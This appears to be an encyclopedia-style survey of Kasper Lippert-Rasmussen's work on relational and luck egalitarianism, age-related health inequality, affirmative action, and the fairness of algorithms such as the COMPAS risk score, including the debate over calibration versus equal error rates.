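In *Relational Egalitarianism* (2018), Lippert-Rasmussen gives the relational view, a rival to luck egalitarianism, a more central place. He argues for a comprehensive egalitarianism that includes both distributive and relational concerns. A Danish review of the book, also titled *Relational Egalitarianism*, suggests that he might be expected to attack the relational view because he is a leading luck egalitarian, but reports that he does not reject it.

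Two of his encyclopedia examples show why someone might want both. In one, a caste society assigns each newborn to a caste by a fair lottery. Everyone starts with the same prospects, but the society hardly seems just, and the relations between castes are an obvious explanation. In the other, the two castaways have no relations with each other, so neither can treat the other as an inferior. If it is still unfair that one of them has the barren island, relational equality can't explain why.

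Lippert-Rasmussen argues that once we spell out what relating as equals involves, the relational view faces many of the same problems as luck egalitarianism, though critics of luck egalitarianism sometimes write as if it avoids them. One problem concerns responsibility. If I expect others to keep making up for my foolish choices, I may not be relating to them as an equal, so a relational egalitarian also needs a view about which burdens people should bear themselves. Another concerns time, because two people might relate as equals at every moment or only over their lives as a whole.

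Relational egalitarians usually explain their ideal by listing what it excludes, such as domination, exploitation and stigma. In *Moral Equality and Age Discrimination* (2023), Lippert-Rasmussen argues that this isn't enough, since people don't relate as equals just because they don't relate as unequals. Some items on the list may not be about equality. Suppose two people each have a gun and could shoot the other at any time, but out of respect neither ever interferes with the other. On a common definition, each dominates the other, because each has the power to interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices. This is bad, but neither is the other's superior. He draws the same conclusion about mutual exploitation and mutual stigma. Marginalisation can't be mutual in this way, because it requires some people to be at the centre and others at the edge.

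He adds that people can oppose domination without believing in moral equality. Many people think that humans have a higher moral status than dogs but still object to humans dominating dogs. He wants the objection to domination, like the objection to wrongful discrimination, to hold even if the critics of moral equality are right. But if domination is bad for reasons unrelated to equality, a complete theory of justice will need more than a combination of luck egalitarianism and relational egalitarianism.

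### Old age and poor health

The two kinds of equality can conflict. In a lecture described in Aarhus University's *23rd Pavia Graduate Conference in Political Philosophy*, Lippert-Rasmussen argued that health differs much more between age groups than between men and women or between rich and poor, but that philosophers have written little about these differences. *Is it unjust that elderly people suffer from poorer health than young people?* (2019) compares what the most plausible versions of both views imply about these differences.

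Luck egalitarians usually compare whole lives. Suppose Eva dies at 40 after a healthy life, while Frida lives to 85 but is ill for the last 15 years. Frida has 70 healthy years, 30 more than Eva. If she had stayed healthy, the gap would have been 45 years. Her illness makes their lives less unequal, which is presumably why Lippert-Rasmussen concludes that, under realistic conditions, luck egalitarian justice favours old people being in worse health. No sensible luck egalitarian would want to make Frida ill, because welfare matters too, but that reason comes from outside luck egalitarian justice.

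Relational egalitarians who care how people relate at each moment reach the opposite verdict on many of these inequalities. If doctors dismiss an old woman's pain as normal for her age, it doesn't help that they took her seriously when she was 30. Lippert-Rasmussen also proposes a social model of old age, like the social model of disability, on which much of the disadvantage of being old comes from how society is organised. For example, a man with weak legs may be stuck at home mainly because the buses have high steps. Lippert-Rasmussen concludes that we have to balance the two concerns, and suggests that the relational one matters more in this case.

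In *Luck Egalitarianism* (2016), he discussed Unequal City, an imaginary place where the old live in miserable, overcrowded homes and the young in lovely ones, although everyone passes through both and so has an equally good life overall. He suspected that we are bothered by the lack of community between young and old, and said that this need not be a matter of egalitarian justice. By 2019 he had changed his mind, counting such relational concerns as egalitarian and letting them outweigh distributive ones. He has since argued that age is less different from race and sex than people think. Some people die before 40, and people can become old in senses other than years lived at very different ages. This weakens the usual defence of treating age groups differently, which is that everyone gets old.

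In *Equality, value pluralism and relevance*, Meijers and Vandamme (2019) criticised the pluralism of the 2016 book for giving political agents no way to decide when justice conflicts with freedom or community. According to Axelsen, Bidadanure and Meijers (2019), who introduce the symposium on the book in *Equality, Responsibility and Justice*, Meijers and Vandamme suggest that Lippert-Rasmussen either add rules for such conflicts or settle them by appeal to people's capacity to care about things for their own sake, which he takes to be the basis of moral equality. He wrote a "Reply to critics" for the symposium. The problem is arguably more pressing for his later view, which has conflicts within equality as well as between equality and other values.

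### Affirmative action

Affirmative action aims to improve the position of a disadvantaged group, usually in education or employment, by giving its members special consideration. In *Making Sense of Affirmative Action* (2020), Lippert-Rasmussen applies the term to measures ranging from quotas, which reserve places for a group, to outreach, such as advertising jobs where its members will see them. He also considers schemes for groups other than women and African Americans, including people in poor health and speakers of minority languages.

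He examines six arguments for affirmative action:

- **Compensation:** it makes up for past wrongs.
- **Anti-discrimination:** it counteracts discrimination that is still going on.
- **Equality of opportunity:** it gives people chances that their background would otherwise deny them.
- **Role models:** a woman who becomes a professor of surgery shows girls that they could too.
- **Diversity:** students and colleagues learn more from people who are unlike them.
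- **Integration:** it brings together groups that live and work apart.

He rests his case on the arguments from discrimination and equality of opportunity, which he finds the strongest. The compensation argument faces the difficulty that affirmative action often benefits the descendants of the victims and burdens the descendants of the wrongdoers. Sarkar and Chow (2022), in their review *Making Sense of Affirmative Action by Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen*, report that he considers this the strongest objection to affirmative action. The diversity argument is weak because it depends on what a group adds to the classroom, not on whether anyone has treated its members unjustly, and an unusual but privileged group might add just as much. Sarkar and Chow find him more sympathetic to integration, since he grants that affirmative action can make society more inclusive for everyone.

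The anti-discrimination argument avoids the problem about descendants, because it concerns people who face discrimination now. If a hiring committee underrates women without noticing, a rule that favours women in close cases can offset the bias without removing it. Such a rule may also break down stereotypes over time. Sarkar and Chow think this argument sets the book apart, because it presents affirmative action as a way to achieve formal equality, in which selectors judge everyone by the same standards, whereas most defenders of affirmative action appeal to equality of results.

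The equality of opportunity argument fits well with luck egalitarianism, since nobody chooses to be born into a group with poor prospects. The fit is imperfect because a quota for an ethnic minority may mostly help its richest members, and the applicant who loses a place may be a poor member of the majority, who has also had bad luck. For a luck egalitarian, this is a reason to design schemes carefully, perhaps by considering income as well as ethnicity, rather than to give up on them.

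Lippert-Rasmussen argues that all five of the main objections are either flawed or quite limited in what they rule out.

The first objection is that affirmative action is reverse discrimination. According to Sarkar and Chow, he denies this because raising the status of disadvantaged groups is a necessary means to a legitimate goal. This is puzzling given his own definition of group discrimination, since a quota that excludes a man because he is a man treats him worse because of his sex. His point is easier to accept if he means that the exclusion need not be *wrongful* discrimination. The man may still lose something that matters, and a defender of the quota has to show that its benefits justify that loss.

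The stigma objection is that colleagues will assume that anyone who benefits from a scheme is incompetent. This can happen, but they may have thought so before, so the objection depends on whether the stigma is worse than it would be without the scheme. The mismatch objection is usually that students do badly at universities they would not have got into without help, though Sarkar and Chow use the term for schemes that fail to benefit the group they are meant for. Both versions depend on evidence about particular schemes. Ishida suggests in *Making Sense of Extended Affirmative Action* (2024) that affirmative action should involve less mismatch than the alternative policies.

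The publicity objection applies only to institutions that hide how much weight they give to race or sex, so it is a good reason for openness but not an objection to open schemes. The merit objection is that jobs and places should go to the best qualified. Sarkar and Chow point out that the qualifications employers ask for often have little to do with the work. If the selectors are also biased, affirmative action may bring the results closer to merit. The merit objection is stronger where the tests are good and the bias is small.

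Lippert-Rasmussen concludes that many affirmative action schemes have a strong justification, but that whether a particular scheme does depends on its context. A legislator who accepts this doesn't have to vote for quotas, or for any scheme where there is little discrimination to counteract and opportunities are already fairly equal. She would need to compare the scheme with the alternatives, including outreach and doing nothing. But she could no longer reject every scheme just because it treats people differently by race or sex. Her country's law may still reject schemes for that reason, even if they are morally justified. *Reconciling Concern for Fair Equality of Opportunity and Strong Affirmative Action* notes that the US Supreme Court has since rejected affirmative action in college admissions.

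## How did his work come to bear on the fairness of algorithms?

Lippert-Rasmussen wrote about predictions based on group statistics for years before he turned to algorithms. Statistical discrimination means treating a person according to what is statistically true of a group they belong to. An insurer does this when it charges a 19-year-old more because young drivers have more accidents. Hinsch (2026) gives a less comfortable example in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*. If women leave senior posts for family reasons more often than men, an employer may hesitate to promote any woman, including one who has never considered leaving and might well object to being judged by her group.

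In "We Are All Different", a 2011 article in *The Journal of Ethics*, Lippert-Rasmussen examined the common claim that people have a right to be treated as individuals. Almost any evidence about a person depends on generalisations. A glowing reference, for example, is useful to an employer only because people with glowing references tend to do well. So the right can't forbid generalising, though it may require the employer to use whatever other relevant information he can reasonably get. An employer who does this treats a female applicant as an individual even if her sex is one of the things he considers. Lippert-Rasmussen concluded that statistical discrimination isn't wrong in itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, he also argued that equality sometimes requires us to ignore individual differences and treat everyone the same.

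Lever thinks the concept appeals to philosophers partly because it lets them test their intuitions across cases such as jobs, security and insurance, and notice when an emotive example has swayed them. Lippert-Rasmussen later used algorithms in much this way, comparing a computer's predictions in court with a committee's judgements about job applicants.

He came to the subject through a workshop that CEPDISC and the University of Copenhagen held online in November 2020. He and the Copenhagen philosopher Sune Holm then edited a 2023 issue of the journal *Res Publica*, which included articles based on several of the talks. In their introduction, *Discrimination, Fairness, and the Use of Algorithms* (2023), they explain that philosophers have mostly asked why discrimination is wrong, and could take it for granted that apartheid laws, for example, were discriminatory. Algorithms raise a new problem,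 because people often disagree about whether they involve any discrimination at all.

Some contributors thought that algorithms pose a problem for his own definition of discrimination. In an abstract for the *Copenhagen Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Shalom Chalson objected to his condition that the victim must belong to a socially salient group, because machine learning can sort people into new, unnamed groups and systematically disadvantage them. In the journal issue, Nappo and colleagues argued that someone can complain of discrimination only if belonging to a different group would have changed her chance of getting the same prediction.

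### The COMPAS dispute

Much of this debate goes back to COMPAS, a program that many US courts use in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. It scores offenders from 1 to 10 according to how likely they are to reoffend compared with other offenders, using information such as their criminal record, job and housing. It doesn't use their race, but in 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that it made different mistakes about black and white defendants. Lippert-Rasmussen gives the figures in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, a chapter he presented at a conference in Lund in 2022. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had wrongly rated 44.9 per cent of the black defendants and 23.5 per cent of the white ones as dangerous. These are its false positive rates, the shares of people without the predicted trait whom a tool wrongly predicts to have it. Among defendants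 who did reoffend, it had wrongly rated 28.0 per cent of the black defendants and 47.7 per cent of the white ones as safe.

Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, accepted these figures but replied that its scores were calibrated across groups, meaning that people with the same score are equally likely to reoffend whichever group they belong to. Without calibration, a black offender with a score of 8 might be no more dangerous than a white offender with a score of 6, and a judge who punished the black offender more harshly because of his score would seem to be treating him unfairly.

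ProPublica and Northpointe could both be right about the numbers because black and white defendants had different base rates, meaning that different shares of each group reoffended. Suppose a tool labels people high or low risk. Let *b* be a group's base rate, *t* the share of reoffenders the tool labels high risk, and *f* its false positive rate. The share of high-risk people who actually reoffend is then

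*tb* / (*tb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

If *t* and *f* are the same for two groups but *b* is higher in one of them, this share will also be higher in that group, so the label means something different for each group. Only a tool that makes no mistakes can avoid the problem for both labels. Computer scientists proved versions of this result soon after ProPublica's article appeared.

Lippert-Rasmussen notes that the base rates are uncertain, because courts know who has been charged or convicted again, not who has reoffended. If the police are quicker to charge black people, the recorded gap will be larger than the real one.

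### The hiring committee

In *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), Lippert-Rasmussen argues that calibration isn't necessary for fairness. He defends the same view in the Lund chapter, where he imagines 500 men and 500 women applying for a position. Past sexism has kept most of the women from getting the experience they need, so 180 of the men are qualified but only 20 of the women. A hiring committee judges from the applications who is qualified, and for both sexes it is right about 90 per cent of the qualified applicants and 90 per cent of the unqualified ones.

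| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, and the committee passes them | 162 | 18 |
| Unqualified, but the committee passes them | 32 | 48 |
| Qualified, but the committee rejects them | 18 | 2 |
| Unqualified, and the committee rejects them | 288 | 432 |

The false positive rate is 10 per cent for both sexes (32 of 320 unqualified men and 48 of 480 unqualified women). But 84 per cent of the men who pass are qualified (162 of 194), compared with 27 per cent of the women (18 of 66), so the committee's verdicts are badly miscalibrated.

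Still, the committee doesn't seem biased. Researchers usually look for bias in hiring with audit studies, in which they send employers applications that are identical except that some have a man's name and others a woman's. An audit study would find nothing wrong here, because no applicant would have got a different result by being of the other sex. Lippert-Rasmussen sees no reason of fairness to correct the committee's verdicts, and thinks many people would agree. But then three claims, each of them plausible, can't all be true:

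1. A lack of calibration doesn't make hiring unfairly biased.
2. Hiring and sentencing don't differ in this respect.
3. A lack of calibration makes sentencing unfairly biased.

He keeps the first two and rejects the third.

In support of the first, he asks what would happen if the committee gave every man five extra points. More unqualified men would pass, so the verdicts would be closer to calibrated. But until they were fully calibrated, anyone who thinks calibration is necessary would have to say that the men could still complain of bias, even though the committee was favouring them. In his example, even passing all 500 men wouldn't achieve calibration, because 36 per cent of them would be qualified, which is still more than 27 per cent. The committee would also have to be stricter with women.

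The philosopher Brian Hedden thinks calibration is the only one of the usual statistical criteria that fairness requires. He argues that an uncalibrated score treats people differently because of their group. Lippert-Rasmussen replies that the opposite is true in the hiring case, because the committee would have to take sex into account to make its verdicts calibrated.

His case for the second claim is less conclusive, as he admits. He thinks it is up to others to show that hiring and sentencing differ, and he answers four suggestions about how they might:

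- **COMPAS is an algorithm and the committee isn't.** But suppose a computer reached the same verdict as the committee on every applicant. It is hard to believe that applicants could complain of bias in one case and not the other.
- **Punishment harms people, while a job benefits them.** But we could also describe avoiding a long sentence as a benefit, and we wouldn't change our minds about fairness if the job turned out to be a bad one.
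- **Applicants offer evidence about themselves, while COMPAS relies on statistics and court records.** But if employers used statistics, and offenders could choose whether to have COMPAS assess them, he suspects that our views about calibration would stay the same.
- **The state runs the courts and shares the blame for the unequal base rates.** But people who care about calibration would probably still care if the offenders were recent immigrants whose disadvantages came from injustice in another country.

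The first reply is convincing. The others depend more on his guesses about what people would think, and someone who doesn't share his reactions could still reject the second claim.

To reject the third claim, he borrows an argument from Robert Long, who also thinks that calibration is necessary for fair procedures. Long imagines a black defendant who didn't reoffend but was detained, and who complains about the higher false positive rate for black people. If he had been white and everything else in his file had been the same, COMPAS would have given him the same score. Long concludes that the difference in false positive rates gives him no reason to wish he belonged to the other group, and so no complaint about the procedure. (In reality, a white man in his place would probably have gone to a better school and lived in a safer area, but Long can say that this is a matter of social justice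 and not of fair procedure.)

Lippert-Rasmussen points out that the same reasoning works against calibration. An unqualified man whom the committee rejects might complain that women who pass are more likely to be unqualified. But his chance of passing by mistake was 10 per cent, and it would have been the same if he had been a woman. If Long's argument shows that unequal false positive rates aren't enough to make a procedure unfair, it seems to show the same about a lack of calibration. It may even count against achieving calibration in the hiring case, because if the committee took sex into account to do so, a woman would have reason to wish she were a man.

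In Hedden's own example, people in two rooms each hold a coin with a known bias, and an algorithm reports that bias as the coin's chance of landing heads. This seems perfectly fair, but the algorithm's error rates differ between the rooms if one has more coins that favour heads. The example is a good reason to think that fairness doesn't require equal error rates. It doesn't show that fairness requires calibration, and it is compatible with the hiring case. The coin algorithm has all the relevant information about each coin, so its scores are calibrated automatically, whereas the hiring committee has incomplete evidence, and the same application makes it more likely that a man is qualified than that a woman is.

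Lippert-Rasmussen doesn't think that equal error rates are the right test either, and writes, "Perhaps neither calibration nor parity defines algorithmic fairness." His revised third claim is that a lack of calibration is unfair in sentencing unless it results from different base rates. Miscalibration can still be evidence of bias. If men and women were equally qualified on average and the committee's verdicts were miscalibrated, we should suspect that the committee was judging them by different standards.

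In the Lund chapter, Lippert-Rasmussen goes further and suggests that courts could in principle promote fairness by adjusting scores to equalise error rates. This doesn't quite follow. If calibration isn't necessary, one objection to the adjustment disappears, but we still need a reason to make it, and Long's argument casts doubt on whether unequal error rates alone are enough. In the 2024 article, Lippert-Rasmussen claims only that we should allow some violations of calibration. Even in the chapter, he doesn't recommend that judges treat black and white offenders' scores differently, because judges also have to consider crime prevention and political legitimacy.

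In *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022), Loi and Heitz reach a similar conclusion by going clause by clause through the narrower definition of discrimination in his 2013 book. The most important clause concerns whether many acts of the same kind would make a group worse off. In their first case, an app predicts how likely people are to enjoy a film, and its scores are accurate for women but not for men. Men waste evenings on films they were unlikely to enjoy, so the app discriminates against them. Equal error rates might not help. Suppose that enjoying a film is worth +1, disliking it −1 and staying away 0. A bad recommendation leaves a man 0.8 worse off on average if he had a 10 per cent chance of enjoying the film, but leaves a woman only 0.2 worse off if she had a 40 per cent chance.

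In Loi and Heitz's second case, a judge uses uncalibrated risk labels that have equal error rates for men and women. The only harm they count is keeping someone in prison who wouldn't have reoffended. Men and women who wouldn't reoffend run the same risk of this, so Loi and Heitz say there is no discrimination. That conclusion depends on leaving reoffenders out of the comparison. If we averaged the harm over all prisoners, the sex with the lower reoffending rate would suffer more, because the judge could wrongly detain a larger share of its members. But the two cases show that calibration can matter more when people use scores to make their own choices than when someone else uses the scores to decide about them.

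The question isn't settled. Hinsch argues that the only formal test of a computational procedure's fairness is whether its predictive values are equal across groups. The hiring committee's predictive values aren't equal, so to keep this view he would have to say either that the committee is unfair to men or that computers must meet a standard that committees don't have to meet.

### Compounding injustice

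In the hiring case, the women lack experience because of past sexism. Lippert-Rasmussen mentions in a footnote that this suggests another way to resolve the conflict between the three claims. Calibration would make things worse for women, whom employers had already treated unjustly, while in the COMPAS case it works against black defendants. If it is wrong to compound an injustice, calibration may be objectionable in both cases for that reason. He doesn't adopt this solution, because he doubts that there is any basic duty not to compound injustice.

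The idea of compounding injustice comes from Deborah Hellman. Someone compounds an injustice by disadvantaging people because of facts that result from an earlier injustice against them. Lippert-Rasmussen's example at the Copenhagen workshop was parental leave. Suppose women take more leave than men because of unjust pressure to look after children, and employers then prefer men because they take less leave. The employers have their statistics right, but they use the effects of one injustice to justify a further disadvantage. An algorithm trained on accurate data could easily compound injustice in the same way.

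In *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World* (2022), Lippert-Rasmussen accepts that compounding injustice is often wrong but disagrees with Hellman about why. He thinks people confuse the supposed duty not to compound injustice with what he calls the proportionality duty, a duty not to disproportionately disadvantage people who are already unjustly disadvantaged.

The two duties usually have the same implications, but not always. Suppose a bank turns down two customers who are both poor because of past injustice. It rejects one because she has no savings, which is a result of the injustice, and the other because of a rule about the age of her house, which is unrelated to the injustice. Only the first refusal compounds an injustice. But if both women lose equally from being refused, the bank has the same reason to help each of them under the proportionality duty.

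Lippert-Rasmussen's main objection is that people can compound an injustice without showing any disrespect. He thinks the proportionality duty fully explains what is wrong in such cases, while disrespect may be part of the explanation in others. On this view, if COMPAS wrongs black Americans by using facts that result from past injustice, that is because doing so is disrespectful or burdens them disproportionately. The difference matters to someone designing an algorithm, because removing every piece of data that reflects past injustice could still leave a disadvantaged group with a disproportionate share of the burdens.

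Benjamin Eidelson also doubted Hellman's idea at the workshop, but he worried more about the future. If injustice has left some people with fewer qualifications, an algorithm that measures qualifications accurately will keep giving them fewer opportunities. Making the algorithm more accurate makes this problem worse. This seems an important addition to Lippert-Rasmussen's view, since a series of decisions might entrench a group's low position even if each imposes only a small burden.

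### Discrimination by proxy

Leaving race out of the data, as COMPAS does, doesn't guarantee that race won't affect an algorithm's results. At the same workshop, Tom Douglas and Ben Davies discussed what happens if machine learning finds a perfect proxy, a combination of other facts that picks out exactly the members of one race. They argued that, on some accounts of discrimination, using such a proxy is plausibly as wrong as openly using race.

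It isn't clear what kind of discrimination this would be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a firm that fires everyone under five foot ten, in an imaginary world where all women are shorter than that and all men are taller. If the manager thinks only about height, this doesn't look like direct discrimination, because he doesn't treat anyone differently for being a woman. But it doesn't look like ordinary indirect discrimination either, because the rule affects every woman and no men, just as an explicit rule against women would.

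In *Neither Direct, Nor Indirect*, Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre and Lippert-Rasmussen (2025) propose a third category alongside direct and indirect discrimination, which they call "non-direct discrimination". They argue that it includes important kinds of algorithmic discrimination and helps explain some cases of implicit bias.

Lawyers might prefer to extend the existing categories. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) argues that under European Union law, some algorithms that use proxies discriminate directly. A court would have to establish that a feature could stand in for a protected characteristic, such as sex, and that the algorithm used it that way. The category matters because European law gives employers much more room to justify indirect discrimination than direct discrimination. A third category would need its own rule about justification. It would also need a boundary, because proxies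 are rarely perfect, and a feature that picks out 95 per cent of women and 5 per cent of men is hard to place.

*Wrongful Discrimination* has a chapter on algorithms, which Lippert-Rasmussen counts among the harder cases for accounts that explain why discrimination is wrong by appeal to harm, disrespect or social inequality. Accounts based on disrespect have trouble with algorithms, much as they do with indirect discrimination, because a program has no attitude towards anyone and its designers may have meant no disrespect. Frej Klem Thomsen raises a different problem for harm-based accounts in the *Res Publica* issue, which is that decisions made without an algorithm are sometimes even more discriminatory. If a court would otherwise rely on a prejudiced judge, a biased program might leave black defendants better off.
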